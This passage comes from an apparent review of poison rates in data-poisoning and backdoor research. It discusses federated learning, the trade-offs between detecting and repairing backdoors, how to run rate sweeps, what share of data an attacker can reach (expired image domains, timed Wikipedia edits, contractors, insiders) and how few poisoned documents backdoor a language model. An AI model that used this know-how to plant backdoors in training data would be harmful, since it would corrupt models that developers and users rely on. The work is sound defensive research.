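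Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning, and their results support this with respect to the clients' data and devices. The results are much weaker evidence about the poison rate, because both settings used the same shares, from 1% to 10%, and the study contains no run at 20% or 50%. The gap between the two settings therefore shows the effect of uneven clients, and the claim that high shares exaggerate the danger still depends on the argument about cost.

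The two critiques also disagree about what is realistic. Chen and colleagues use shares of up to 10%, which is a hundred times the limit that *Back to the Drawing Board* sets for data poisoning and a thousand times its limit for model poisoning. *Back to the Drawing Board* describes even 1% of Gboard's installations, or 10 million phones, as an impractically high share. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) call any share below 20% realistic and test up to 10%.

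Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the simulations. With 100 clients, the lowest rate an experiment can test is 1%, which is a single attacker. The numbers also come from different sources. *Back to the Drawing Board* reasons from the cost of taking over devices at the scale of a large app, while Chen and colleagues repeat that argument but take their range from earlier attack research. In a hospital network with 100 members, one compromised member is plausible and already amounts to 1%. Calling a rate "realistic" therefore means little until the researcher names the system and the attacker's access to it.

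Neither critique has changed research practice much. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) still makes 20% of clients malicious from the first round. Operators have largely ignored the research. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms, of which only three include a defence against poisoned updates. They suggest complexity and computing demands as reasons, so the low uptake does not prove that operators consider the threat small.

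### Detectors that need plentiful poison

High rates can also make a detector look better than it is if it relies on finding a group of similar suspects. FoolsGold, for example, treats clients as attackers if their updates are too similar. *XFED* varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 30% and found that FoolsGold performed poorly with few attackers and improved as their number grew. Operators are likely to face 1% or less, so a test only at 30% would have overstated how well FoolsGold would protect them.

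Heavy poisoning within each client has a similar effect. In *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls 20% of clients but adds poisoned examples equal to only 1.25% of each one's clean examples, so roughly 0.25% of all the training data is poisoned. Syros and colleagues explain that clustering works well when clients poison much of their data, because their updates then lie far from the honest ones, but that the updates are nearly indistinguishable when clients poison little.

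They tested seven existing defences against such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, under ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 86% and 97%. None of the defences gave consistent protection. One worked reasonably well in some combinations but failed when the learning rate was low. Their own method, which adds a step that retrains the shared model on artificial data, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.93%.

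The experiment shows that defences can fail against light poisoning, but it is weaker evidence that the same defences would have withstood heavy poisoning. The researchers also varied the training settings, which caused much of the failure. Their 20% of malicious clients is also far above any limit in *Back to the Drawing Board*. The poison rate was therefore high as a share of clients but low by another measure, which readers can easily miss if a paper reports only one percentage.

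Published results often don't rule out this risk. *FIDELIS* (2025) describes a defence in which a separate model checks each client's update. With 25% of clients malicious, it usually detected 95–100% of the bad updates after six epochs (passes through the training data). The paper also reports the shared model's accuracy with 5% to 45% of clients malicious, and describes the defence as robust up to 35%. The lowest share tested is 50 times the 0.1% that *Back to the Drawing Board* treats as practical. The defence may work equally well at 0.1%, but an operator cannot tell from these results. An operator with very few malicious clients would also need to know how often the defence rejects honest updates, since false alarms matter more when poison is rare.

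### Why an attacker might choose less poison

Even an attacker who could add more poison might hold back, for a reason given in *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023). In the paper's setting, a developer trains an image classifier on data from the web and can both inspect the finished model for a backdoor and repair it with a small set of trusted images. Using more poison, which the paper calls over-poisoning, helps the backdoor survive repair but makes it easier to detect, while under-poisoning has the opposite effects.

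To measure detection, they trained sets of clean and poisoned models and scored each one with an inspection tool. The tool searches for a pattern that triggers the suspect model but has no effect on a repaired copy. Their detectability score is the probability that the tool rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results for a small visible trigger on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs).

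| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison rate (share of images) | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% | 0.96 |

An attacker on CIFAR-10 who accepts a 69% success rate needs only five poisoned images, which this tool can hardly detect. With 20 images the backdoor works nearly every time, so adding more barely helps. A test at a poison rate of 10% would use 5,000 images, 250 times as many as that 20-image attack. On ImageNet the attacker has a harder choice, because an attack with 100 images is hard to detect but rarely works.

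The trade-off is that a backdoor planted with less poison can be easier to remove. Using 1% of the clean training data, Lukas and Kerschbaum could remove a CIFAR-10 backdoor planted with ten images, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing one planted with 2,000 images lowered it by nearly two points. In one ImageNet experiment with correctly labelled poison, they could repair the models trained on less poison but not the one trained on the most. They found no data-poisoning attack that both escaped detection and survived repair, and they argue that researchers underestimate defences by testing detection and repair separately.

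A rational attacker would therefore avoid very high rates if the developer both inspects and repairs the model. But in the CIFAR-10 results, detectability stopped rising much once the attack succeeded almost every time. In a separate comparison with 50 poisoned images, it was 0.76. Beyond that point, the attacker has a reason to add more poison, because it makes the backdoor harder to remove but hardly more visible to this tool. Only something else would deter the attacker, such as the difficulty of placing more images or a filter that examines the data before training.

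The best amount of poison for an attacker also depends on which defences the attacker expects. If the developer repairs every model but never inspects any, over-poisoning has no drawback for the attacker at that stage. An attacker who places images on the web without knowing how many the developer will collect may also prefer to place too many. A high rate can therefore be a fair test of a repair method if the attacker could reach it, but it would be too easy a test for a method that inspects the model.

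### When the estimate is wrong

A test at the realistic rate is only as reliable as the estimate of that rate. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the operator already has adequate protection against fake accounts. Without it, one malicious client can pose as several, as in the simulations in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), and the attacker's share grows without further break-ins. *Back to the Drawing Board* sensibly recommends that an operator with millions of fake accounts fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning, but an operator who does not know about the fake accounts will not act on that advice.

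An error in the estimate is especially harmful when the developer has tuned a defence to it. With the trimmed mean, for example, the developer sets the number of malicious clients expected in a round. If that number is one, the server discards the single highest and the single lowest value for each parameter. Suppose ten clients submit values for one parameter, where honest clients send 1 and malicious clients send 100. With one malicious client, the server discards the 100 and the average is exactly 1. With two, one value of 100 remains among the eight the server keeps, and the average rises to about 13.

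This problem remains even if the developer estimates the overall share correctly, because random selection makes the number of malicious clients vary between rounds. If 1% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 clients per round, it will pick one malicious client every two rounds on average. But it will pick two or more in about 9% of rounds, so a developer who prepared for only one would be exposed in about 45 of 500 rounds. Syros and colleagues describe the same problem with clustering defences, which assume that malicious clients are a minority in every round. They respond by keeping a record of each client's behaviour over many rounds.

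Developers can guard against an estimate that is too low by testing somewhat above it, and the strongest evidence for testing at the realistic rate already depends on such tests. *Back to the Drawing Board* could recommend norm-bounding against data poisoning by 0.1% of clients because it had also tested 1% and 10%. The defence still held at 1%, but attacks became effective at 10%, so an operator can see how large an error in the estimate the defence would tolerate.

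## The case for reporting results across a range of rates

A third view is that researchers should run a rate sweep and publish all the results, because no single poison rate is the right one. A sweep repeats the evaluation at several rates, from the lowest at which the attack works to rates beyond the attacker's reach. An attacker can place less poison than their access allows, so a developer needs to know the worst result anywhere in the attacker's range, which may not be at either end.

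### Curves in earlier research

The idea of reporting results across a range of rates is older than most poisoning defences. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, recommends a "security evaluation curve", which plots a model's performance against the strength of the attack, such as the number of poisoned training examples. The curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses, and it makes comparisons between defences fairer.

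Similar curves are common in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a trained model. In that work, the attacker's budget is the size of the alteration. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, asks researchers to plot attack success against the budget and extend the plot until the attack always succeeds. If it never does, even with unlimited alterations, the attack is probably faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also prefers curves to success rates at one budget, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) says the curve should be the main tool for guiding evaluations.

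One of the checklist's tests does not carry over to poisoning. In that test, a fall in attack success as the alteration budget grows points to a mistake, because a larger budget can only help the attacker. Extra poison, however, can help the defender. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, with 0.1% to 10% of training images poisoned. For four defences that train the finished model further on clean images, attack success on CIFAR-10 tended to rise with the poison rate and then drop sharply.

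The researchers examined one such drop, between poison rates of 5% and 10%. At 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean repair images correctly before repair, so further training hardly changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly and the same training changed it much more, which may be why the backdoor weakened. Testing only at 10% would have made this repair method look far more reliable than testing at 5%.

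### The rates that researchers use

In their 2025 survey of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that the most common poison rates were 1% and 5% of the training examples. Only 5% of the papers tested a rate of 0.5%, and 10% tested 20%. Abad and colleagues call the usual choices "arbitrary, typically low" and argue that these choices make studies hard to compare and bias the results in favour of defences. Many papers also do not report how often the attack succeeds without a defence.

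Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 15 defences against five backdoor attacks, at poison rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They used four kinds of neural network and three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes). They kept each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated how well several defences could work.

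On MNIST, several defences often stopped attacks at poison rates up to 5% while preserving the model's accuracy on clean images. At 20%, more attacks succeeded and accuracy fell. On ImageNet-1K, most defences either failed to stop the backdoor or ruined the model's accuracy, even at 0.5%. The table gives some of the average attack success rates and clean-image accuracies at the four poison rates.

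| Dataset and defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| CIFAR-100, NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| CIFAR-100, PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |
| ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 71% |
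| ImageNet-1K, I-BAU | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1–2% |

A curve of attack success should appear beside a curve of ordinary accuracy, because a defence can also damage the model. I-BAU had low attack success rates on ImageNet-1K, but these don't show that it is a useful defence, because the model it produced could hardly classify anything. Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, however, its model was only about 13% accurate even when there was no poison, compared with about 80% without a defence.

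NAD and PDB appear to do better at poison rates of 5% and 20% than at the lower rates, but this may be because the mix of attacks changes. The averages at 5% and 20% presumably leave out Narcissus, which was one of the hardest of the five attacks to stop. Narcissus leaves labels correct, so it can poison only images from a single class, which is at most 1% of CIFAR-100.

The steep rise for Spectral Signatures is also difficult to interpret. The paper gives one undefended success rate for each attack and network, with no breakdown by poison rate. On one CIFAR-100 network, the WaNet attack succeeded 48% of the time on average without a defence. If WaNet was weak at a 0.5% poison rate and strong at 20%, part of the rise could come from the attack growing stronger while the filter stayed the same. On ImageNet-1K, the AdvDoor attack's success rate never exceeded 0.07% without a defence, so any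 defence would look perfect against it.

### Two opposite complaints

Abad and colleagues object that testing at low poison rates makes defences look better than they are, while critics of federated-learning research object that high rates exaggerate the danger. Both can be right, partly because they are criticising different practices. Backdoor papers typically poison 1% or 5% of the examples, while the criticised federated-learning papers gave the attacker 20–50% of the clients.

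The two complaints also use different standards. The survey compares the usual rates with those at which defences break, whereas the federated-learning critics compare them with the rates an attacker could achieve. One per cent of ImageNet-1K is more than 10,000 photographs, which may be far more than an attacker could insert but still too few to show where a defence fails.

Whether a poison rate counts as high also depends on the attacker. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a malicious developer who trains a language model to give slanted answers on a topic and offers it for download. This attacker can poison all the fine-tuning data. They observe that earlier work mostly used rates of 5% or lower, which suits an outsider who has to avoid notice. They test both low and high rates and call the high ones stress tests, though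 even 100% is realistic for their attacker.

Low poison rates do not favour every defence. *BackdoorBench* concludes that attacks with more poison may be easier to defend against. Reporting results across a range of rates lets readers who worry about bias in either direction look at the rates that concern them.

### How to run a sweep

A sound sweep has roughly these steps:

1. Describe the attacker, estimate the realistic range of poison rates and record it before seeing any results. State the unit, and give the poison count beside each rate.
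2. Choose the rates. Begin with zero, to show what the defence does to a clean dataset. Include the lowest rate at which the undefended attack works, and continue past the realistic range until the defence fails or the attack cannot use more poison.
3. Fix the detector's threshold and all other settings.
4. At every rate, train models with and without the defence. Report attack success and ordinary accuracy for both.
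5. Run some additional tests that change the poison rate and the poison count separately.
6. For a detector, report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%.
7. Repeat each test with different poisoned examples and random starting points, and show how much the results vary.
8. Plot the curves and mark the realistic range on them.

The fifth step is necessary because a sweep on a dataset of fixed size changes both the poison rate and the number of poisoned examples. Three tests are enough for a first comparison: 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, 100 among 100,000, and 1,000 among 100,000. The first two have the same count, while the first and third have the same rate. Souly and colleagues found that the count also mattered more than the rate when they planted backdoors during fine-tuning. A contrast-based detector's performance might still depend on the rate, even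 in an experiment where the attack's success depends mainly on the count.

Thresholds have to stay fixed across poison rates because the developer does not know the actual rate. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which defends models that write hardware designs, notes that defenders in general do not know it. A researcher who picks the best threshold at each rate uses information the developer would not have. It is fairer to set the threshold on data known to be clean, for instance at the score that flags 1% of it.

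Fixing the false positive rate prevents a detector from appearing to improve just because it flags more examples. Precision is unsuitable for this because it depends on the poison rate. Overall scores can also hide false alarms. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that examines images sent to a finished model, using the same threshold for every attack and dataset. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the detector had a 98.4% chance of ranking a random triggered image above a random clean one, but at its fixed threshold it flagged 69% of the clean images from the attacker's target class.

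If poison in the dataset changes the scores of clean examples, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean data beforehand may flag 5% during the sweep. Researchers should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold they fixed in advance, and also the true positive rate at the threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives, for each poison rate. The fixed threshold shows what a developer would get in practice, and the adjusted one allows comparison between poison rates.

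Repeating runs matters most when the attack or the defence is unstable. Abad and colleagues ran one attack ten times against each defence on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.5%. Ordinary accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them, so a bump in a curve drawn from single runs could easily be chance.

Published sweeps follow some of these steps. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* reports attack success with and without its defence at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so readers can see that the defence stopped attacks that would have worked. Hou and colleagues tested only rates at which the undefended attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, which also avoids crediting the defence for attacks that would have failed anyway. But their lowest rate was 2%, or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Lukas and Kerschbaum planted a reliable backdoor using 20 images from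 the same dataset.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1% to 50%, but for attacks that leave labels correct, the rate is a share of the target class rather than the whole dataset. In a dataset with ten equal classes, 50% of the target class is only 5% of the data. The paper also omits these attacks at 1% because they are too weak. Even at 10%, two of them reached success rates of only 48% and 2%. Omitting the defended results is reasonable, but plotting each attack's success without a defence would show the poison rate at which it begins to work.

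### An invented sweep

In a hypothetical example, a developer filters a dataset of 100,000 examples with a contrast-based detector whose false positive rate is 1%. Whether the backdoor works depends only on how many poisoned examples remain after filtering.

| Poison rate | Poison count | True positive rate | Poison left | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
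| 0.01% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 10% | 45 | 4% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 12% | 88 | 35% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 45% | 275 | 90% | 70% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 97.5% | 50 | 98% | 4% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 99.8% | 20 | 99% | 2% |

Suppose a paper reports only the last column, and only for poison rates of 0.05% and 2%. Attack success is 3% and 4%, so the defence seems to work at both low and high rates. But the undefended results show that the attack failed at 0.05% even without the filter, which removed only five of the 50 poisoned examples at that rate. The filter stopped a working attack only at 2%.

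The missing rates are the ones that matter most to this developer. An attacker who can place up to 500 examples will place all 500 and succeed 70% of the time. An attacker who could place 10,000 would also do best with about 500, because the filter is more likely to catch larger amounts. A test at that attacker's maximum would have missed this weakness, as would a test at the lowest rate.

### Cost and selective emphasis

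The main objection to sweeps is the computing time they require. With adversarial examples, researchers can find the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify each input, sort the results by size and draw the whole curve without training anything. For most poisoning defences, each new point on the curve requires training another model. The successful runs in the survey by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 experiments, or about an hour and a half each. At that pace, testing one defence at six rates with ten repeats, on all their attacks, networks and datasets, would take 3,600 runs and about 220 days, not counting the undefended models.

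Researchers can avoid some of this computation. They can train the undefended models once and reuse them for every defence that works on a finished model, and *BackdoorBench* offers poisoned data and trained models for download at several poison rates. The detection rate of a pointwise detector with a fixed threshold only has to be measured at one poison rate. For other filters, researchers can measure detection as they dilute one set of poisoned examples with more and more clean data, and train a full model at only a few rates. Starting with widely spaced rates and adding more where the results change quickly also saves runs, but it can miss a narrow peak such as the one at 0.5% in the invented sweep.

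The other objection is that a sweep gives researchers more results to choose from. They can put the favourable results in the abstract and the rest in an appendix, or average over a range that suits the defence. In the invented sweep, attack success with the defence averages about 18% over the six rates. Adding tests at 20% and 30%, each with a success rate of 2%, would lower the average to about 14%, although the defence would be no better against any attacker. Researchers can limit this freedom by publishing the realistic range before the experiment and making the worst result within it their headline figure, though that figure then depends heavily on their estimate of the range.

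## How much poison an attacker can place and how much is needed

A poison rate of 1% may be far more than one attacker could place and far less than another could. To judge whether a test uses too much poison, a developer needs to estimate the most poison an attacker with a given kind of access could place and the least that would make the attack work. Researchers have measured how much poison an attack needs far more thoroughly than how much an attacker can place.

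### Web pages collected for pretraining

Developers pretrain large models on text and images from the web, where anyone can publish. Early poisoning research mostly assumed that the attacker's material would end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how an attacker could ensure this and how much it would cost.

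Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can replace its images, though not the captions. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year.

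For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of about 100,000 photographs of faces. The share was higher in FaceScrub because more of its domains had expired, but it came to only about 600 images, compared with about 200,000 in LAION-400M.

To test whether such small shares could do harm, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The replaced images had to have suitable captions, so they were picked from domains that cost $1,000 in total. An attacker with $60 might not find enough suitable images.

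These prices date from before six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash of each image. The hash acts as a fingerprint, so the downloading software can reject any image that has changed. This check blocks the attack completely, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Developers who run the check lose most of the available images, so some may skip it and remain exposed.

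An attacker can also use Wikipedia, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in the dataset, even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of snapshots was predictable. They made no edits themselves, but estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would be included in the snapshot.

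Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used this 6.5% figure to estimate an attacker's reach. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, a family of open language models, so they concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. But 6.5% is the chance that an edit survives into a snapshot, so an attacker would have to edit every article to reach that share. Carlini and colleagues expected bans and limits on editing to prevent this, so 0.27% is better read as an upper limit than as a realistic rate. Placing a small number of poisoned articles is much more plausible, since by the same estimate about 3,850 attempted edits would put 250 altered articles into a snapshot.

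There is no comparable estimate of the share for the rest of the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines, but that does not establish how much of a dataset one attacker could fill.

### User feedback and fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, some of which come from outside contractors or users. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but say the feasibility of this is less studied than that of web poisoning. Zhang and colleagues consider poisoning at this stage less practical because companies often check such data by hand.

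The realistic poison rate can be higher when contractors or users supply the data, as simple arithmetic shows even without measurements. If 50 contractors each write an equal part of a 10,000-example dataset, one dishonest contractor controls 200 examples, or 2%. For user feedback, the rate depends on how many accounts an attacker can run and how much the developer accepts from each, much as an attacker's share of clients in federated learning depends on how many clients they can run. If a developer collects a million ratings and accepts up to 50 per account, an attacker needs 200 accounts to supply 1% of them.

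### Insiders and models that generate training data

An insider with permission to change a company's training data could replace an entire fine-tuning dataset. Forethought names employees, outside hackers and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers but doesn't estimate what share of the data any of them could control. The company's records and reviews are the main limit on how much data these attackers can poison. Forethought suggests, for instance, that companies use data generated midway through training only if they can trace and vet its origin.

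A compromised model can have the same reach without a break-in. Developers often use one model to write fine-tuning examples for another. If the first model is compromised and writes the whole dataset, the poison rate can be 100%, so testing a defence on a fully poisoned dataset is realistic in that case.

That 100% applies only to one stage of training. A fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens, which is about 0.002% of a 260-billion-token pretraining dataset. Researchers should therefore report the stage of training as well as the unit when they give a poison rate.

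| Access | Estimated reach | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expired image domains, $60 a year | At least 0.01% of images | 2023 prices, no hash checks |
| Expired image domains, $1,000 | At least 0.05% of images in LAION-400M | 2023 prices, no hash checks |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Up to 0.27% of pretraining tokens | An attempt on every article, with no bans |
| One of 50 contractors | 2% of fine-tuning examples | Invented example |
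| Insider or compromised data-writing model | Up to 100% of fine-tuning examples | Control of the whole dataset |

A test at a 1% poison rate would therefore use more poison than an attacker could realistically place by buying domains or editing Wikipedia, but less than a dishonest contractor could place in the example.

### Which attacks survive at 0.1% and below

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison placed in pretraining data still has an effect after the developer turns the model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. They counted an attack as persistent if the chatbot behaved measurably differently from one trained without poison.

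| Planted behaviour | 0.1% of tokens | 0.001% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies | Persisted |
| Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | Persisted | Not tested |
| Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Persisted | Not tested |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Did not persist | Not tested |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack on harmful requests failed because the models never reliably learned to give coherent answers to them, not because of the safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more poison than the others.

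They tried lower rates only with the gibberish attack, their most powerful. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1% and was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but they found no clear persistence at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the poison rate or the poison count.

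### The same count in larger datasets

Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the two. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

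Poisoning with 250 documents was enough for every model size and every dataset size. By the end of training, perplexity rose by more than 200, four times the threshold for success. The backdoor appeared at similar points in training across sizes, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The token counts are consistent with the earlier study. The 100 documents that failed contained about 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that worked contained 420,000. Both counts fall between the 100,000 tokens at which Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect and the million at which they saw one. The match is only approximate, because Souly and colleagues measured this backdoor before any chatbot training.

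A second set of experiments varied how the poison was mixed into the data. Each run continued the training of a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Some runs had poison in every batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update), and others in every second or fifth batch. The share of poison within those batches also varied. Across overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

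The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when poison made up a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so each example contributes less when many are in the same batch. They expect realistic attacks to be too sparse for this to matter, but in high-rate tests each poisoned example may have less effect than it would at a realistic rate.

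### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

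They fitted a formula to the Llama results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In the fitted formula, a larger dataset lowers the attack's success rate, but each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which weakens this effect. If the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could also fit the results, so this one is not reliable beyond the sizes they tested.

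However, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training recipe, so a count measured under one recipe may be wrong for another. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each update, to a sixteenth. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

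### How a fixed percentage drifts away from the threat

If an attack needs a fixed number M of poisoned examples, the poison rate it needs in a dataset of N examples is M/N, which falls as the dataset grows. A test at a fixed rate p uses pN poisoned examples, which is pN/M times as many as the attack needs, and this ratio doubles when the dataset doubles. The table applies this to the 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each that planted the gibberish backdoor. The last row assumes that the number of documents needed stays the same far beyond the tested range.

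| Training tokens | Rate of 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% test | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 | 14 |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 95 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 620 |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million | 24,000 |

A test fixed at 0.1% of tokens therefore becomes less and less like the smallest working attack. An attacker may still be able to place that much poison if the Wikipedia ceiling of 0.27% is correct.

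A fixed poison rate can be too low in a small dataset and higher than needed in a large one. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoning 1% of 1,000 examples would give ten poisoned examples, too few for the attack to work. Poisoning 1% of 100,000 would give 1,000, which is 11 to 20 times as many as needed.

Models that learn from images and captions together show a similar pattern. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) held the poison rate fixed while increasing the size of the dataset, and found that attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. We would expect this if the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples.

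### Behaviours that need more poison

The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes a model secretly use a software tool, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the number needed was more than ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch to German.

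The share of poisoned examples still mattered, because when they outnumbered clean ones, the model showed the behaviour even without the trigger. A test at such a high rate would therefore involve a different attack, one that a developer could notice in ordinary use.

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could teach a model a more complex behaviour, running an attacker's command after the model had been trained to operate a computer. They counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 0.0% at every model size they tried with 250 poisoned documents, and never above 1.4% with 2,500. When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the success rate for the largest model averaged 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

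The document counts are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because the poisoned documents here were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens. Two hundred and fifty of them contain roughly 50,000 tokens, about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. But the attack still rarely worked with 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Document length therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Training on clean data after pretraining may explain some of it, as may the complexity of the behaviour.

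These results do not show whether the complex backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. The researchers ran each combination only once, and success rates in repeated runs at a 0.1% poison rate had ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% in one case. For now, a developer who fears this attack has no good basis for assuming that 250 documents, or some larger fixed number, would be enough for it to succeed.

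### When clean data counteracts the poison

If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that never appears in ordinary text, the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned documents. Adding more clean documents therefore hardly weakens the backdoor.

By contrast, adding clean data dilutes an attack that shifts a model's behaviour broadly. For example, an attacker might want a model to repeat a false claim whenever the subject comes up. If the dataset contains 1,000 documents with the correct claim and the attacker adds 250 with the false one, 20% of the documents on the subject are false. If the number of correct documents grows to 10,000, the same 250 make up only 2.4%, and the attacker needs 2,500 to get back to 20%. If the model's answers roughly follow the balance of claims in its training data, the attacker needs the same share of documents at any dataset size, so the number needed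 grows with the dataset.

In this example, the attack depends on the proportion of documents on the subject that are false. If an obscure subject has only ten correct documents, 250 false ones would make up 96% of the documents on it, however large the rest of the dataset is. An overall poison rate that is high enough for a broad attack on a neglected subject may therefore be far too low for one on a well-covered subject.

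Souly and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that clean data can counteract poison if the clean data contradicts the planted behaviour. They took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. One hundred such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In the earlier experiments, tens of thousands of ordinary English examples mixed with the poison had made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the contradicting examples came after the poison, and ordinary clean data can also weaken a backdoor when it comes after the poison.

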